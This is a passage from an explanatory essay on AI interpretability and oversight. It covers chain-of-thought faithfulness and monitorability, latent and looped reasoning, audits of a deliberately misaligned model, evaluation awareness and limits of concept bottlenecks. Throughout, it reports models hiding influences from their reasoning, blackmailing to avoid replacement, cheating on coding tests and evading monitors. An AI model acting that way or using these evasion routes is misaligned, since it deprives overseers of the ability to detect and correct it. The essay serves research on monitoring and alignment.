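If he is right, people lack a huge number of useful concepts, but none of them need be alien. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they understand it well and build instruments to detect it. They might learn to understand a texture the same way, by measuring it and displaying it in a visible form. Freiesleben mentions tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier, though these show only where a pattern is, not what it is. He considers it an open question whether people could understand such concepts in principle.

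Together, these studies make it likely that models use concepts people lack. No study has yet shown that a machine concept is beyond human understanding, and it isn't clear what experiment could show this.

### Who has to understand?

Whether a concept is beyond human understanding also depends on who has to understand it and what help they have. If understanding a concept meant that one person could grasp it without writing anything down, much of human mathematics would be beyond human understanding too.

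Strong explanatory optimism sets an easier standard, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi have in mind people with enough time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools. But a tool can replace understanding as well as support it. Using a spreadsheet to see how a conclusion changes with each assumption may help someone understand the conclusion better, but a person who asks an AI model whether a concept applies and copies its answer can be right every time without learning anything about the concept.

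A community can understand more than any one expert. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a kind of algebra. The proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, mostly in journal articles published over half a century. Few if any people have read it all, but mathematicians rely on the parts that others worked out.

Mathematicians can divide up a large project because each of them can use someone else's theorem without going through its proof. Researchers could divide up an AI model in the same way if they could summarise what each part does in a few sentences. This would be harder if the effect of each part depended on most of the others. Each researcher might then understand one part well, while nobody understood how the parts together produce the model's behaviour.

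The weak principle of optimism seems much more plausible for a community of experts with good tools and many years to work than for one person with a few minutes to decide whether to trust a model's answer.

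## Does the reasoning a model writes down show how it reached its answer?

Someone with only a few minutes to decide whether to trust a model's answer may be able to read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, but won't study its activations. The chain of thought is mostly in ordinary language, so nobody has to label features or invent words. If it were a complete record of how the model reached its answer, the size of human vocabularies would hardly matter.

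A chain of thought is partly a record and partly a working tool, like the paper on which someone does long division. People write down the steps that are too long to do mentally, but they may leave out the steps they can do in their heads.

### Why long reasoning goes through text

A language model produces each token by passing activations up through its layers, so layer 3 can't use what layer 30 computes. Later steps can read internal states stored from earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what the layer below it computed, so layer 3 can read only layer 2's results. Results from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

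In 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al.). It concludes that any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text the model writes at some point.

Suppose a model has 30 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 100 steps that each depend on the one before. The model reaches step 30 at its top layer and can go no further. If it writes down its intermediate result, the bottom layer can pick this up and continue from step 31. Writing results after steps 30, 60 and 90 is enough to finish. (Real layers don't divide up work this neatly.)

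Whether a model has to write out its steps depends on how many must be done in sequence, not on the total number. Adding 100 numbers one after another takes 99 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only seven rounds. A model can do all the additions in a round at the same time, so it may not need to write out any steps.

The text also contains very little of the model's state. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while the 4,096-number activation described earlier can hold up to 65,536. For example, a written "42" gives a result without showing how the model got it.

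Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model can't do without writing from tasks where it merely tends to write. In the second case, the text can be missing or irrelevant without affecting the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a tester asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still answered correctly, since recalling one fact is a short computation.

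Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the part they changed. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran this test by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the effect in the 2023 study varied substantially from task to task.

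### How often models mention what influenced them

A more common test is to add something that could influence a model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more complete. When models were rewarded in training for exploiting hints, they learned to use them more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

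Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Models switched 10,276 times with the five text-based kinds of hint.

Young scored these cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", then passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

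| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contained this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
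| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The result for the professor hint depends heavily on the definition. Nearly all the texts seem to mention the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude did not classify the reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. A model can write "the professor thinks B, but let me check" and then reach B by an argument it would not otherwise have made.

By Claude's scoring, the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, and 94.8% with the other method. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Because the three figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ so much, none of them shows what share of its reasoning is honest. The rates may also be somewhat too low, because a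 model unsure of its answer could have switched to the hinted one by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

The chain of thought was at least more informative than the final answer. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the models were told in the prompt to select one option, which doesn't require discussing hints.

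One objection to all these tests is that leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which studies models with three to eight billion parameters, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a student who overhears that the answer to a physics problem is C might look for a derivation of C and find a valid one. The written solution would correctly show why C follows, but not why the student tried C first.

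This is a good objection to calling the text a lie, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether something improper influenced the answer. Korbak and colleagues point out a different weakness in using the tests for that purpose, which is that the tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can easily do it without writing about it. How often models mention hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often they would mention plans that take many steps.

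### What a monitor can find in the text

A reader can catch a particular kind of misbehaviour without a complete record of a model's reasoning. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can infer specific facts about a model's behaviour from its text. The reader is usually another AI model.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) splits monitorability into legibility, whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models scored high on both. But a language model gave the scores, and it may be able to follow text that people can't. A text can also have high coverage even if the model reached its answer some other way, as with the student's derivation of C.

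OpenAI uses a suite of tests in which a monitor answers a question about what a model did, and researchers compare the answer with the truth. In some tests, the question is whether a planted change influenced the model, as in the hint experiments. In others, the question is which steps the model took to solve a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model's output has a certain property, such as containing code that cheats on a test.

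The score, g-mean², is usually calculated by multiplying the share of real cases that the monitor detects by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero.

By this measure, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference arises because Astra more often writes little or nothing before it acts. When the chains of thought are longer, the gap mostly closes, except in two of the test settings. In one of these, a patient's stated opinion shifts Astra's answers to health questions, while the chain of thought gives reasons that look independent of that opinion.

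Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final outputs did better than they had with Sol. In some settings this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In other settings, according to OpenAI, it was an artefact of the test.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave both models competition maths problems and allowed no written reasoning. Astra solved about half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol reached that success rate only on problems that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a smaller outside test in which models had to keep track of a variable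 through a series of additions without writing anything. Astra managed about four times as many steps as Sol. This test covers only one type of task, but it doesn't use competition problems, so Astra's result is less likely to come from having seen the problems in training.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with this control can more easily write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. In tests where Astra was told to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide its reasoning on tasks that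 required it to write at length.

### Does the text stay in ordinary language?

Language models start out writing much as people do because they learn from human text, but nothing in their structure requires their writing to stay readable to people. Developers then train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. If an odd abbreviation or a word used in a new sense leads to more correct answers, this training will favour it, whether or not people understand it.

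Smaller experiments had already shown this could happen. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which word meanings shifted as small language models learned to play communication games with each other. It also cites Jose (2025), who found that leading reasoning models sometimes write illegible and apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. The paper's own results suggest that this drift arises when reinforcement learning trains models on unfamiliar reasoning tasks.

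A nonsensical passage might be a private shorthand, or it might be noise that training doesn't penalize because only the final answer earns a reward. For example, the strange words that Mistral produced when asked about its new word were probably errors. The two possibilities call for different responses, but a reader can't tell them apart just by reading the passage. A familiar word that has changed its meaning is worse, because the reader has no reason to question it.

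Much of the drift so far is milder. OpenAI's system card quotes GPT-5.5's reasoning about an awkward instruction: "Need comply. But analysis can be minimal. Need solve." People can easily follow this. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or Sol. Its reasoning is still generally understandable, but unclear phrases are more frequent, and AISI expects that only some of them would make sense with more context. Preliminary evidence also suggests that the text becomes harder to read late in long tasks, when reading it would be most useful.

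Most people never see this text. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI has hidden its models' chains of thought from users since its first reasoning model. Showing users the text would put OpenAI under pressure to train it to look good, which would make it less informative about what the model is doing. Outsiders get summaries instead, but in AISI's tests, up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

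### Reasoning without words

A model could also skip the text and pass its activations back to itself, which researchers call latent reasoning. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model's final activation becomes its next input without the model first choosing a token. This second route from the model's last layer back to its first can carry thousands of numbers instead of a token's 17 bits. *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026) builds on Coconut.

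Looped transformers do something similar within a single token. The best-known early example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. Its first layers turn the text into an activation. A middle block of layers then starts from random numbers and updates them repeatedly, using that activation each time. The final layers turn the result into a token.

During training, Huginn's block ran an average of 32 times per token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, a forum post from September 2026, the model could effectively use 64 runs per token after training, although it had rarely done that many during training. Users could therefore have it do more computation without making it write more or adding layers.

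A model that runs its layers in a loop can do more steps before it has to write anything down. If the 30-layer model from earlier could run all its layers four times before each token, it could do 120 steps in a row, enough to finish the 100-step problem without writing any intermediate results.

The appeal of reasoning in activations is efficiency. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes written reasoning as often redundant and argues that activations can hold the same reasoning far more compactly, or keep several possible solutions open at once. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The gain may be smaller in practice. A commenter on the forum post who had read the paper on Loopie, a looped model from July 2026, puts its advantage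 at about 30% faster computation.

People lose the intermediate text but not necessarily everything, because a model that has learned to stop after any number of loops must be able to turn its state into a token after each one. People who had worked with Huginn reported under the same post that they could decode its state after each loop. Another commenter tried this with the looped model Ouro and found that more than 95% of tokens were the same after every loop, and that the rest often changed only in phrasing. These are informal reports about small models. Even if they are accurate, one token per loop records much less than a paragraph does. Tools that read unspoken concepts from activations might recover more, but they also make errors.

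Latent reasoning has not replaced written reasoning in leading models, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Looped models have used fewer loops as they have grown. According to an AI-written literature summary in the forum post, Ouro uses four loops and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, uses two.

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra, a flagship product, uses loops. Looping only adds computation between tokens, and Astra still writes a chain of thought, although Kahn's article gives the impression that a looped model writes only its final answer. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to The Information's report that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to the forum post, this is reassuring, since running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, and nobody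 considers an ordinary 64-layer model unreadable because of its depth.

Critics worry more about future models that run more loops. Making an ordinary model deeper requires training more layers, which is expensive. A developer may be able to make a looped model deeper just by running more loops, and might gain an advantage over competitors by doing so. No one knows whether hundreds of loops would be useful in a large model.

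### A fragile opportunity, or too little to rely on

Korbak and colleagues call written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity", and their case doesn't depend on the reasoning being complete. Models have often written about their misbehaviour in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack", and monitors that read this reasoning have caught cases that monitors checking only actions missed. If the most dangerous plans are also long, a model will have to write part of them down.

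The best practical evidence for this view comes from the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened.

The opposing view is that people will trust the text more than they should. Young warns of a false sense of security if models leave out what influenced them. A commenter on the forum post calls chain-of-thought monitoring "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety". Another is still undecided but thinks people would judge their risks more accurately if they couldn't rely on it. Calling it unsound seems too strong, because a written plan to break into a server is good evidence of such a plan, whatever else the model leaves out. But the sceptics are right, and Korbak and colleagues agree,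 that harmless text is weak evidence of harmless reasoning if the model could have done the harmful part without writing.

The disagreement is therefore about how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, which changes with each generation. Korbak and colleagues list several ways the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning could disappear, including more reinforcement learning, training that rewards reasoning for looking good, and new architectures. They also leave open whether a model would need much reasoning to cause the most serious harms.

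Pachocki was one of that paper's authors. Fourteen months later, in *An Alien Mind*, he writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
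- Models have become much more capable without any written reasoning.

Loops are not on this list, and OpenAI's researchers say loops had little to do with Astra's decline. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, doubts that greater capability explains the whole decline, because the drop is larger than earlier trends would suggest. It also notes that OpenAI's explanation, if right, is worse news, because a company can remove loops from its next model but is unlikely to make the model less capable. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI has not published enough about how Astra works.

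OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, acknowledges that monitorability has decreased from GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of the company's research, but also says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI adds that it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit.

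## How much loss can people who oversee AI accept?

How much a description of a model can leave out depends on what the person overseeing the model needs to do. Someone fixing a bug can use a description that is mostly wrong, but such a description isn't enough to certify that the model will never do a certain thing.

### What the description is for

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in paragraphs. In one case, Russian kept appearing in the descriptions well before the model answered, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The tool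 gets many details wrong, but if this lead had been false, the researchers would only have wasted a search.

Predicting behaviour requires more. A company that wants to know how often a model will refuse its customers' requests needs a description that gives roughly the right rate. It can tolerate mistakes about individual requests, especially if they cancel out.

Someone looking for rare misconduct needs a description that keeps the evidence in nearly every bad case, because mistakes don't cancel out. Certifying that a model is safe is harder, because the certificate also covers situations that nobody has tested.

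### One bad transcript in ten thousand

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts of a model's work, and in 100 of them the model does something seriously wrong. Nobody has time to read them all, so people read short summaries. The summaries show signs of the misconduct for 90% of the bad transcripts, and false signs of misconduct for 1% of the others.

| | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts |
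|---|---|---|
| Summary shows a sign | 90 | 9,999 |
| Summary shows nothing | 10 | 989,901 |

The summaries are correct for 99% of the transcripts, but summaries that never showed a sign of misconduct would be correct for 99.99% and would be useless. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a summary is good enough for this job.

The alarms are useful even though more than 99% of them are false. If people can recognise misconduct when they see it, they can dismiss the false alarms and find 90 of the 100 bad cases by rereading the 10,089 flagged transcripts in full, which is about 1% of all the transcripts.

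People can't recover the other ten by rereading, because their summaries look just like those of 989,901 harmless transcripts. The evidence is still in the full text, but people have no reason to open those ten rather than any others. If they read another 10,000 at random, they would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten.

A second summary, made by a different method, might help. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, it will catch about nine of the ten cases the first one missed, but it will also raise about 9,900 more false alarms. If both methods leave out the same thing, the second will catch none of the ten. The 90% figure also depends on the model not trying to keep its misconduct out of the summary. A developer who measured that rate on careless mistakes would learn little about how often the summary reveals deliberate deception.

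Whether ten missed cases are acceptable depends on how much harm they cause. Ten rude answers in a million would be a good result for most products, but ten break-ins would be a disaster.

### Looking for a hidden motive

To measure how much a tool helps an investigation, researchers need a model whose hidden behavior they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

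The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour, not just list examples of it, and show that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder succeeded in 12–15% of runs, even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

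Searching the training data could work even better. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often found the documents about the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage. The autoencoder is therefore mainly useful when nobody has the incriminating data or knows where to look for it.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor might lack. Earlier work had shown which layer of this model represents the flaws of reward models, and they trained the autoencoder there. When they trained autoencoders at a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular habits but never reward models.

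An improvement from under 3% to 12–15% is large, but most audits still failed. A failed audit is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit would find it 15% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%. Ten failed audits would bring it down to about 2% if their errors were independent, but if all ten read the wrong layer, they might provide little more evidence than one.

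The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to output, also detected the secret. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the same misaligned model just before it answered. "Reward" and "bias" often appeared among the top 25 words, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a normally trained version. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor without the normal version for comparison would have had to notice these two among words like "chat" and "assistant".

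### Does the model know it is being tested?

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Models sometimes write that suspicion down, but they could also have it without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They described its activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and counted the response if any description indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they counted 16% of responses, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for a popular set of coding problems and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

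The researchers recommend using these percentages only to compare one set of responses with another. They are not estimates of how often the model believes it is being tested. If descriptions wrongly mentioned an evaluation for one token in 1,000, and the errors were independent, checking 50 tokens per response would produce a false alarm in about 5% of responses.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers could not check the descriptions against ground truth. Instead, they varied things that ought to affect the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test questions to sound more natural, and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measured suspicion generally moved in the expected direction, though some differences were too small to be reliable.

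The results were less encouraging in a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, because the autoencoder found suspicion less often than the model stated it outright. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written statement of suspicion did not mention it. This comparison is the closest the study comes to checking the descriptions against something known.

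Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a similar chance to blackmail someone and removed the lens directions for about 30 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 responses to 13. The model still refused in most cases, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour doesn't depend only on suspecting a test. The edit may also have caused some of the 13 attempts by disrupting the model's reasoning in other ways. Still, people who saw only the original 180 responses would have had no sign that an edit could lead the model to attempt blackmail.

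The two tools partly agree about where the model is suspicious. The autoencoder flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in a set of audit transcripts. A simple score based on the lens is higher for a randomly chosen flagged position than for a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time. This is moderately good evidence that both tools detect something real, but they could share mistakes.

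The autoencoder and the lens gave different results for one of the Russian answers. Russian appeared in the autoencoder's output before the word "vodka", but not in the lens's. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the tools as aids for an automated auditor, they used conclusions from the autoencoder study as the correct answers, so the difference counted against the lens. The autoencoder was probably right, because the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". But overseers usually won't have such a simple test when two tools give different results.

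### A translator that repeats what people believe

People could train a second AI to read a model's activations and answer specific questions about them, instead of interpreting a general description. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail even if every question and answer is in plain English.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. People use it to choose actions that lead to good results, but some actions might only make the results look good. For example, a thief could put a photograph of a diamond in front of a vault's camera and steal the real diamond. To predict the video, the AI may represent the theft and the photograph, but people who watch the video will think the diamond is safe.

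So people train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They watch many videos, write their answers and reward the reporter for matching them. Two kinds of reporter would do well. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into English. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

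The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so those examples can't show which one training has produced. They differ when the photograph is in front of the camera, but people would label that video "yes", so training on it would reward the human simulator's wrong answer.

*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. A larger vocabulary wouldn't solve this problem, since people already have words for a diamond in a vault.

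One proposed remedy is to favour simple or fast reporters, in the hope that translating is easier than simulating a person. But translating could be harder if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. Another remedy is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, because a translator can give different answers about two videos that look the same, while a human simulator should give the same answer.

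The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a way around this second remedy. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without being any more truthful about the diamond.

These counterexamples show how the training could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Alex Mallen and colleagues found some reason for optimism in 2023, when they trained models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on easy questions could often still recover the right answers to harder ones from the models' activations. However, the researchers already knew the answers to the hard questions, which nobody would know in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues.

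Existing tools such as activation oracles come close to being reporters. Researchers train these models to answer questions about activations, using cases where the text makes the answer clear. Whether they work in other cases depends on how well the training generalises. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question could change their scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle was asked about a response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and it gave a made-up explanation about a memorable brand name.

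The natural language autoencoder avoids some of this because most of its training doesn't use human answers. But descriptions can score well in that training and still be false, as the autoencoder with the false start showed. The autoencoder may therefore not be a direct translator either.

### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

A description can also be accurate on every case researchers check but wrong on new kinds of cases. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks that included strings of nested brackets. They simplified the models, for example by keeping only the most important directions in their activations or by grouping similar activations. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones. In some cases, the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version did not.

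A simplified description of a model can pass every check and still fail on new inputs. For example, a model that matches brackets has to keep track of all the open ones, because each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. If the strings researchers use for checking never have more than five brackets open at once, a description that treats six open brackets and seven as the same state will be perfect on those strings. It may fail on a string with seven, even if the full model gets it right.

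A description can also cause the opposite error, leading overseers to expect good behaviour in a situation where the model behaves badly. This error is more dangerous for them because they are often most worried about situations that are rare or impossible to reproduce in a test.

Later work found a similar problem with a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". According to this explanation, the model finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other one. This method shouldn't work if both names appear twice. But in 2024, Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that the model still did well on such sentences, using largely the same parts. The original researchers had found the right parts of the network but had not fully explained what those parts do.

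People using a tool can also miss a problem if they test the model on the wrong inputs. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's answers. On requests unrelated to code, it showed no such sign, so someone who tested the model only on general conversation would have found nothing wrong.

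### Limits on what the missing detail can do

Testing more inputs makes such failures less likely but can't rule them out. To do that, researchers would have to show that the details they left out can't have much effect, whatever the input.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalisation to look for such guarantees. Physicists use this set of methods to describe large systems without tracking every particle, while keeping the errors small. Researchers would first choose something to measure in an AI model, such as how likely it is to deceive a user, and decide how large an error they can accept. They would then look for a simpler description of the model and try to prove that changes in the details it omits can't move the measurement by more than that amount.

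For rare misconduct, the acceptable error would have to be very small. Suppose researchers prove that the omitted details can change the probability of a harmful action by at most 0.001 per conversation. Over a million conversations, the expected number of harmful actions that the description doesn't predict could still be as high as 1,000. To keep that number to one, the limit would have to be one in a million.

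This proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a large language model. Greenspan and colleagues expect to find strict guarantees first in toy models and under restricted conditions. In physics, the method often relies on particles mainly affecting others nearby. It is not clear what "nearby" should mean in a neural network, where a small change in one place might have large effects far away. Greenspan and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee that large effects are only unlikely. That might be enough to predict ordinary behaviour, but not to protect against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

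### Making models use human concepts

Developers could build a model that has to use human concepts, rather than translating the model's own concepts afterwards. To identify a bird, a concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people have chosen, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then picks the species using only those predictions. People can read the predictions and correct them, for example by changing the wing colour to brown.

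*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of concept bottleneck with an unrestricted model on three sets of images. It also tested a penalty meant to stop the concepts from carrying unnecessary information about the image.

| Images | Unrestricted model | Concept bottlenecks | Concept bottlenecks with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.9% | 63.9–76.1% | 64.3–77.8% |
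| Animals | 89.3% | 83.6–88.4% | 82.3–88.6% |
| Animals and objects | 86.6% | 79.2–87.3% | 84.5–87.9% |

The bottleneck models were much less accurate than the unrestricted model on birds, but the best of them nearly matched it on the second set and slightly beat it on the third. The bird models got about 95% of the individual concepts right. But if the list has 100 concepts, that is about five errors per image, which may be enough to confuse two similar species. The concepts may also leave out differences that the unrestricted model uses.

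The bigger concern for overseers is leakage, in which concepts carry information that isn't part of their meaning. Many of these models give each concept a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If a model gives "red wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another, the second step can use the difference to tell them apart. A person would read both scores as "the wings are red" and miss the extra information. Yes-or-no concepts can leak too, for instance if the model's errors on an irrelevant concept depend on the species.

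Leakage gets worse when the list lacks concepts the model needs. For one common type of bottleneck, Galliamov and colleagues measured a leakage score of 4.7 with the full list of bird concepts, and 16.3 after they removed the most useful half. The penalty reduced these scores to 2.0 and 13.2. Even with the penalty, the model with missing concepts leaked almost three times as much as the model with the full list and no penalty. People can't list machine concepts they don't have, so a model that needs such concepts may encode that information in the listed ones instead.

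It isn't clear why the penalty works. It is meant to reduce how much information the concepts carry about the image, but in some cases they carried more than in the models without it. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the models without the penalty discard useful information along with the rest.

Leakage also makes it harder for people to correct a model. In the same common type of bottleneck, correcting some of the predicted concepts sometimes made the final answers worse. This could happen if changing 0.93 to 1 erases information that the second step was using.

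These experiments used image classifiers with fairly short lists of concepts that people had already labelled. A general-purpose language model would need a list that covers almost everything people write about, and the model would have more ways to hide information in that list.
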